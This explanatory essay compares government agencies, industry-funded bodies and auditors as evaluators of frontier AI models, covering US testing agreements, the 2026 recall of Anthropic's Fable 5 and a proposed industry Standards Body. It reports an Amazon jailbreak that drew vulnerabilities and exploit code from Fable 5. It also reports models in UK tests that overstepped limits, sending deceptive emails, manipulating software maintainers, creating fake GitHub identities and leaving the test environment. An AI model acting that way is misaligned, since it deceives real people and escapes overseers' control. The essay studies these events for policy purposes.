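# Who should evaluate and certify advanced AI models: industry bodies, governments or international organisations, and the effects on competition

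## What an evaluation body does and who could run one

Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic train general-purpose AI models and release new ones every few months. Before each release, somebody has to find out what the new model can do, whether it could help a user break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, and how well the safeguards against such uses work. The companies do most of this testing themselves, and outsiders do some by agreement with them. These outsiders include two government offices, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these two offices found safety problems which the companies fixed before release. The choice of who should do this work in the long run affects competition as well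 as safety, because a body that decides which models may go on sale also helps decide which companies can compete.

### The basic terms

A developer is a company or group that trains an AI model. Brundage and colleagues also count firms that substantially extend someone else's model as developers, for instance by training it further, but not firms that only build products on one.

Frontier models are among the most capable of their time, but laws and proposals define the category differently. Brundage and colleagues include any model whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. They prefer this to a threshold of computing power or research spending because capability bears more directly on risk. As the best models improve, an unchanged model can drop out of the category.

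Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. An audit is an outsider's check of whether a developer's practices and claims meet a stated standard. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, defines both terms as other industries already use them. Testing determines a characteristic of a thing by a set procedure, and the result can be a number or an expert's opinion about a number. An audit establishes how far the thing fulfils requirements set beforehand, so it can't be done without a written standard.

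Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a model or developer meets a standard. ISO/IEC reserve the word for statements by a third party, meaning one that is independent of the maker and has no interest as a user. They call a maker's own statement a "declaration", and count work by a consultant whom the maker controls as the maker's own. In ordinary usage, governments can certify too. ISO/IEC note that a certificate is not by itself a legal guarantee.

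Accreditation is the approval of an evaluator by a higher body that checks the evaluator's competence and independence. That body's authority often comes from a government, but it can also come from contracts or market acceptance.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

METR, a non-profit that evaluates how much AI models can do on their own, looked at Anthropic in both ways in autumn 2026.

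In September METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, mainly through the API (the interface by which outside software sends requests to a model), but also with a questionnaire and a researcher interview. METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. The evidence came mainly from one task, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and from what Anthropic had disclosed. METR thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The testers had ten business days of access to another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and used five tasks. In its summary of that work, METR (2026) stated that the testing was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

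Between August and October METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR used internal performance data on released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the version of Mythos 5.2 that METR had tested in September, labelled "Model 3 Early", as one piece of evidence among many.

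The same visit produced an audit in the strict sense. Anthropic had published a risk report in August, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared part of it with a private version and with internal data. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could hardly have supported that second finding with only API access to a single model.

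Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing companies as well as testing models because risk comes from the combination of software, hardware and management, and because a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. For risks from misaligned AI, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) likewise calls periodic assessment of a company much more promising than assessing one model at its release. METR was writing for its supporters and had an interest in promoting its own work, but the Anthropic case supports its claim.

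METR got a deeper look, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR accepts no payment for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on developers for access and for free use of their models.

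### Five tasks

METR ran tests and published findings. It had no certificate to issue and no say over the release. A complete system of evaluation involves five tasks:

1. writing the standard that a model or developer must meet;
2. running the tests;
3. issuing the certificate;
4. permitting or blocking release;
5. supervising the evaluator.

One institution could hold all five, but in older industries several institutions often share them. For example, when a manufacturer wants to sell American employers an electric heater that needs safety approval, the standards come from bodies such as the American National Standards Institute, the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (the makers' own trade association) and Underwriters Laboratories. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, chooses which of these standards count, as the testing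 company Eurofins explains in *NRTL Standards*.

A private laboratory then tests the heater. If it passes, the same laboratory certifies it and authorises the manufacturer to apply the laboratory's registered mark, which OSHA treats as the sign that the product meets the standard. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* list follow-up inspections after sales begin among the conditions for recognising a laboratory.

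The laboratory cannot forbid anything. Its mark matters because federal regulations require a recognised laboratory to approve certain workplace products. OSHA traces this requirement to Title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and Eurofins counts 39 product types that it covers. Where no such rule applies, only buyers can press companies to get certified, and sometimes they do. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories as evidence that companies will pay for certification when people avoid products without it.

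OSHA also supervises the laboratories, and it gives the mark its legal force without having to test products itself. It recognises each laboratory only for particular test standards and sites, requires complete independence, audits it thoroughly and renews the recognition every five years, according to Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020), a page by another testing company. Writing standards and testing products are not fully separate roles, since Underwriters Laboratories has done both.

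People who seem to disagree about who should evaluate AI models may disagree about only one of the five tasks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, found such a difference between two developers' plans. Both plans involve outside testing but differ on the fourth task. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment, whereas Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one.

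Certifying AI models differs from certifying appliances in two ways. A heater doesn't change after the laboratory tests it, but developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The standards for AI are also much weaker. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An AI agency could not choose from finished standards as OSHA does, and whoever writes the first ones will have unusual influence.

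### Four institutional forms

Four kinds of institution could do some or all of these tasks. In the summer of 2026, the heads of the three best-known developers each published a proposal, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* matched each proposal to an existing body.

- A government agency is a public body that works under powers and budgets set by law. The example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States and which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, takes as his model.
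- A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members, usually under a government supervisor. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and it is the model that the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, prefers.
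- Licensed private auditors are firms or non-profits that check companies against public standards with a government's permission, as OSHA's recognised laboratories do. In the AI debate such an auditor often goes by the name of independent verification organisation. None of the three chief executives built his plan around this form, though Amodei would accept it for the testing.
- An international body acts for many states under an agreement among them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to oversee civilian nuclear energy, is one of the models that OpenAI's Sam Altman named, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

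These forms can also be combined. Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do the audits while governments set minimum requirements, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones, much as in financial auditing.

### Four yardsticks

An evaluation body is legitimate if the people its decisions bind, and those a dangerous model could hurt, have good reason to accept its authority. A legal mandate, published rules, a right of appeal and independence from the firms under review all help. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall objects to letting a handful of companies or a few powerful states decide AI's direction. Her objection applies both to a body funded by developers and to one country's agency whose decisions affect everyone else. She accepts, however, that a US-led forum would be better than every country improvising alone.

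Speed means both how long a developer waits for a verdict and how long an evaluation body takes to replace a test that models have outgrown. METR spent ten business days on one model and 11 weeks on one company, which gives a rough idea of how long a thorough evaluation takes.

Expertise is the ability to design a sound test, run it and interpret the result correctly. This requires scarce specialists and a lot of computing power. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough of these specialists. Their doubt is reasonable, but several of them work for organisations that do private assessments and so have a stake in the answer.

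Openness to entry means that a new developer can get a model through the process at a cost and delay it can bear. A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that burdens new competitors more than established firms. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it harder. Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. However, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluations would lower barriers for newcomers by making it cheaper to operate across borders. Both effects seem real to some degree. One common test is cheaper than five national ones, but it is still a fixed cost, and fixed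 costs weigh most on small firms.

### Why the choice became urgent in 2026

Governments could put off choosing among these forms while the dangers looked distant. That changed with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find severe vulnerabilities in all major web browsers and operating systems. Amodei, whose company had mostly backed laws that make developers disclose their safety practices, concluded that disclosure was no longer enough. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to withdraw both for a time. OpenAI agreed to offer its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, first to government-approved partners. The same month, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for government testing. By then the government was deciding who could use particular models, with no agreed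 standard for a model to meet. Officials privately admitted to Axios that a wholly hands-off policy was untenable.

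## Evaluation by government agencies

A government agency has two advantages over other evaluators. The law can give it power to stop a developer from selling a model, and it can test models against secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. American officials used both in 2026, although no statute set out how they should review a model.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and tests models only if the developer agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements since August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too, and CAISI renegotiated the older ones to match the Trump administration's priorities.

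According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. This helps evaluators find out whether a model could assist with a cyberattack, which they can't learn if it refuses. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Most private evaluators would find classified testing hard to match, since only people with a security clearance may see the answers to some questions about weapons. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

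The agreements give CAISI no authority over whether a model is released. NIST describes the aim of the agreements as "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI reports its findings and the developer decides how to respond.

### The order of June 2026

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he cancelled the event because he feared the text would weaken America's lead over China. He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). An earlier outline had asked developers for 90 days of access before a model's public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the retreat to industry complaints about overregulation. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order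 on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May, so the final changes were probably small.

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this procedure:

1. Several departments, working through the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberspace. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
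2. A developer may ask whether a model under development qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can secure their systems.

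Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. Press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release, but the wait before general sale could be longer. The procedure is also voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the definition. The order also does not name CAISI. An intelligence agency decides which models meet the definition, and the Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST.

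Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a step in the right direction but objected to the NSA director's discretion. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" it against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. Ten days later the government acted against Anthropic under a different power.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

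Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

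On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the government. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got round Fable's safeguards with prompts that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the same problems to weaker models, that many found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including its own small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

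Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, since every developer's safeguards have such gaps. Applying the same rule to all developers, it said, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It also objected to the procedure. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with transparent and fair rules, and in this case it had received only verbal evidence.

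Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

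Nearly all public information about the evidence comes from Anthropic, including the statement that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The company had a strong incentive to make the Amazon report look trivial. Still, the government can easily check the company's main claim, since anyone with the report could run the same prompts on other models. A sound procedure would include that comparison before a recall, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is a poor reason to recall a model.

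Anthropic says that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it serves, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easy it is to discover. These criteria are sensible, but if the government adopts the scale, a few of the largest companies will have written the standard officials use to judge every developer's models.

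### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had begun showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, before the action against Anthropic. In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a few approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

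Nobody had reported a particular flaw. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that the administration wanted to be sure of the safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the top version as the company's most capable model for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

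The limited preview began on 26 June. Access went first to 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. General release followed on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

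OpenAI objected less sharply than Anthropic. It said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer networks. But it accepted the limits as the fastest route to a wide release.

A White House official denied any approval, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to the companies. Another Axios source said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, which is hard to reconcile with that denial. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but it had just watched the government take a rival's models off the market. Bove makes a similar point about Anthropic, which relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public,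 so open hostility with the administration could have been very expensive.

The GPT-5.6 case is the stronger evidence for government testing. The evaluators saw the model early, the developer changed it in response, and the delay was under two weeks. But outsiders can't tell whether the changes made the model safer, because neither side has explained what they were.

### The unpublished framework

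The June order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. They finished on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but said it would not publish the document. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the document was still unreleased.

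Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the August meetings. According to Axios's *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define those last two conditions. Various officials carry out the review instead of a single office. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees" have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would also restrict a company's internal use of a new model, which most release rules don't cover.

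The framework excludes open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nolan reports opposite predictions about the effect on competition. Companies trying to catch up might gain from facing fewer hurdles, or they might lose if customers came to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed. The exclusion makes little sense for safety, because officials in Washington worry most about the open models of Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But a voluntary American review would hardly attract those developers.

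Secrecy is also a problem because companies that officials did not brief may know too little about the review to take part, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers. In September, 28 organisations from left and right, including the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, warned the president that a framework known only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

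Some secrecy is justified because developers could train a model to pass a published test, and attackers could learn from the test which abilities the government fears most. The June order therefore classifies the benchmark. The framework is not classified, The Next Web reported. The letter's signatories wanted the government to publish the standards, requirements and operating procedure, but accepted that it might have to withhold parts of the framework. Publishing what they asked for would do little harm to security and would let a newcomer find out whether the review applies to its model.

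### Britain, the European Union and China

UK AISI also tests models by agreement with developers and cannot block a release, but it does publish findings that embarrass developers. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access and key safeguards switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They sent deceptive emails, tried to manipulate people who maintain real software projects, and created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. UK AISI said that the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and that its researchers did not fully understand why the models had left the test environment.

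The episode also reflects badly on UK AISI, which had connected the models to the internet. It has since begun to build network controls and real-time monitoring. But because it disclosed the failure, other evaluators can avoid repeating it, and the public learned something about both models that the developers might not have revealed. An agency that cannot block a release can still affect it through such disclosures, as long as the agency controls its own publications and developers keep giving it access.

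The European Commission, the EU's executive, has much stronger powers. The AI Act puts it in charge of supervising developers of general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce their duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers test and document their own models and do not need approval before release under the Act, and the Commission checks afterwards.

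Nolan reports that by early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. The new powers would be hard to apply to such cases, because the harm occurred during testing and the Act mostly concerns models on the market. The European procedure is slower than the American interventions but protects developers more, since the Commission has to act under a published law and a court can review its decisions.

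China's system comes closest to licensing. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued interim measures in 2023 for generative AI services that are offered to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, these include the major chatbots. Companies must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithm with the authorities. Regulators examine a service before they accept the filing, so companies in effect need their approval to launch.

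The Chinese rules cover political content, discrimination and privacy, among other matters, and require services to uphold "core socialist values". They do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. China has mandatory review before launch, which American safety advocates have wanted for years, but designed it largely around what a chatbot might say to the public. The power to block a release is only as useful as the standard for using it, which a government can write to protect itself.

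### Amodei's proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that the United States require testing of AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and have the power to block them. A qualified third party would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

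Only the government could block or reverse a release, and only for one of the four risks and only in light of the third party's assessment. Developers would also have to report serious incidents promptly, protect their models from theft and let experts try to break into their systems.

This is broader than the June order, which covers one risk and is voluntary. It is also narrower than the June directive against Fable 5, because that directive rested on no publicly known independent assessment.

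The main argument against Amodei's plan is that detailed rules would probably target the wrong dangers, and he acknowledges that he thought so himself in 2023 and 2024. He gives his own company's safety policy as an example. When Anthropic bound itself to a fixed list of requirements, he writes, the ones that mattered little could easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. Such mistakes are harder to fix in law, because Congress takes years to amend one, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy. Amodei answers that the dangers are now clear enough to name. This is convincing for cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview had already found severe flaws in real software, but less convincing for loss of control, where evaluators still disagree about what to measure.

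Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since compulsory testing would burden it less than most rivals. The computing threshold exempts small developers at first, but a newcomer must cross it to compete at the frontier. This does not make the proposal wrong, and Anthropic lost more than any other company when the government used such a power without rules. But Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason for someone else to set the threshold.

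### What the aviation comparison leaves out

Amodei compares AI evaluation with the FAA's certification of new aircraft, in which the manufacturer's employees, rather than government engineers, do much of the inspecting.

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. The FAA and the company first agree which safety requirements apply and how the company will show that it meets them. The company then produces the analyses and test results. The FAA has too few engineers to check all of these, and federal law has long allowed it to delegate the work. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which lets a manufacturer set up a unit of its own employees to approve much of the evidence on the FAA's behalf. The company pays and manages these employees. The FAA supervises the unit, can keep the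 most critical or novel questions for itself, and issues the certificate.

Boeing had such a unit when it developed the 737 MAX. The aircraft included new flight-control software, MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Several inquiries examined how the FAA came to certify the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that FAA staff had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the people responsible for certification were not fully informed of the change. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.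 In 2020 the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee reported that Boeing had withheld crucial information, that some of its authorised employees had failed to pass on safety concerns, and that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts.

Some inquiries blamed the FAA's delegation of work to companies, but an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and advised keeping it. Congress kept it, but in December 2020 required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and made it a civil offence for managers to interfere with those employees.

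Amodei's plan is stricter than the aviation system in one respect, because a third party would do the testing instead of the developer's employees. But Boeing's regulators failed mainly because they lacked information, and an outside tester can lack it too. A tester who gets only the finished model may never learn about a late change or a worrying result from an internal experiment. AI evaluators already rely heavily on developers. OpenAI's experts helped CAISI during the GPT-5.6 review, and Anthropic has promised to provide the government with staff, computing power and Anthropic's own evaluations. This help improves the tests, but it also gives developers many chances to influence how officials interpret the results. The House report described much the same influence at the FAA.

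The comparison with aviation is weakest on standards. The FAA could at least check the 737 MAX against detailed written requirements developed over decades of accidents. AI has no similar requirements, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. An AI agency would therefore have to decide how much vulnerability to tolerate, and developers would have much to gain from influencing that decision.

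### Political control of the evaluator

Amodei asks for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" but doesn't say what they should be. CAISI's experience in 2026 shows why such measures are needed.

The AI researcher Collin Burns became CAISI's director in April and held the post for four days, according to a letter to the Commerce secretary from Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives. MeriTalk, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became CAISI's acting director while keeping his existing job.

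CAISI also seems to have lost control over what it publishes. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had received instructions to stop publishing the results of its tests on frontier models. In August, Khanna asked why CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Budd is a Republican and Khanna a Democrat, so the concern came from both parties.

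In the autumn, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Four officials lead the force, which has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). By November, CAISI appears to have been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

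The action against Fable 5 may also have been political. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Bove, Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But the government restricted OpenAI within two weeks, despite having no comparable quarrel with it. Axios' source said officials were simply treating models of that calibre this way. The gentler method used with OpenAI could reflect favouritism, or merely the fact that its model was not yet on sale. The government published no standard and gave no written reasons, so neither Anthropic nor outsiders can tell which explanation is right.

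The turnover disrupted testing less than one might expect. CAISI examined GPT-5.6 in about two weeks under its second director of the year, and impressed the model's developer. Technical staff can evidently keep working while directors change. Trust among developers is harder to rebuild, because they have seen the White House remove a director for having worked at one of them. The rule that seems to have led to Burns's removal also makes recruitment harder, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned it at the companies that build them.

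Critics of the present arrangement want different changes. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, has argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more worried about an agency's power than its secrecy and called the current process a "de facto licensing regime".

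Trahan's approach addresses more of the problems that arose in 2026. A statute could give a civilian office a director with a fixed term, require it to publish its findings without the classified details, and set a written procedure that applies equally to all companies, whether or not the government favours them. It would also answer part of Thierer's complaint, because developers would at least know which powers the government had. The drawback is that the evaluator would be further removed from the NSA, whose staff know more about foreign cyberattacks than any civilian office does. CAISI's agreements already allow for classified testing with experts from other agencies, so a civilian evaluator could use the NSA's knowledge without letting its director decide which models count.

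## Bodies founded and funded by the developers

Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, and those companies can pay for far more testing than a small government office can. A body funded by developers could draw on that expertise and money, and a White House would find it harder to remove its director. But the firms under review would be paying the reviewer. Stockbrokers and nuclear power companies have funded their own reviewers for decades, with mixed results. AI developers moved towards this arrangement twice in 2026, first with a plan for a permanent standards body and then with a short accord that six companies signed at the White House.

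### Hassabis's Standards Body

Hassabis published his essay on 14 July 2026, two weeks after the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. He wants the United States to set up a Standards Body for frontier AI, either as a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA or as a public-private partnership under federal oversight. Most of the money would come from industry, because the body would have to attract leading researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests.

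In the essay he says only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of the open-source community. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority. Winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, would sit alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects. He didn't say who would choose the members. In such a small field, many of the best-qualified candidates have probably worked for a developer or own shares in one.

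The body would pick a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whether it was open or closed and wherever it came from. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, so most start-ups and universities would never deal with the body. Amodei's plan bases its threshold on computing power instead. A benchmark score is closer to what a regulator cares about, but a developer can plan its computing budget in advance and can't know the score until it has trained the model. Hassabis expects companies to want the label, which he told Axios would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have".

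Covering open models would close the largest gap in the government's unpublished framework. Hassabis warned in the same interview that within 18 months open models could have today's cyber capabilities, as well as far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. But it is unclear how the rule would work. A US ban on deployment could stop American cloud companies from offering an untested Chinese model, but anyone could still download it.

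At first, developers would submit their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". This sets no minimum, so a company that submitted a model two days before launch would arguably comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, took the proposal to mean at least 30 days, a much stricter rule. Whoever drafts the body's charter will have to choose between the two readings. Thirty days is about twice as long as METR had for Claude Opus 5.5, but much less than the 11 weeks it spent on Anthropic as a company.

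The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk fields. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help where national security was involved. For models that act on their own, the testers would look for signs of deception and for attempts to bypass safety guardrails. They would also check that developers put digital watermarks on AI-generated images and that a model's written reasoning stays readable to humans. The body would also encourage developers to publish technical descriptions of their models, vet key staff, protect their systems from intruders and fund enough safety research.

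Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would revise its tests often, perhaps quarterly at first, and drop those that had become too easy for current models. Developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would build its own "held-out" tests and keep them secret from developers, so that they could not tune a model to pass. Developers would have the most influence in the early years, when the body decided what a good test looks like.

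Hassabis proposes that once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before their developers could deploy them in the United States. He writes that this requirement "could quickly follow", but he doesn't say who would judge the procedure or by what measure. He also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough, though competitors who agree to slow down may face problems under antitrust law.

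Of the five tasks in an evaluation system, the Standards Body would write the standard, run the tests with government help and announce the result. Under the mandatory system, that result would largely determine whether a release could go ahead. The government would mainly supervise. This gives one institution more tasks than the American system for certifying electrical appliances does.

### Why the idea won support

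Kahn reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, Block and Box endorsed the plan within a week. Altman and Elon Musk, who are bitter rivals, both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed anything resembling a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation.

Supporters can make a good case on speed, since a private body could replace an obsolete test as soon as its staff had written a better one, without waiting for Congress. It could also pay more than the civil service and, unlike CAISI, hire former employees of developers without asking the White House.

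The political argument probably won over most supporters. The Trump administration had said repeatedly that it did not want a licensing system, and the plan would start as a voluntary scheme, keep the body at arm's length from the government and cost taxpayers nothing. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation that this administration would accept. Developers also had clear reasons to want a written procedure after the improvised interventions of June.

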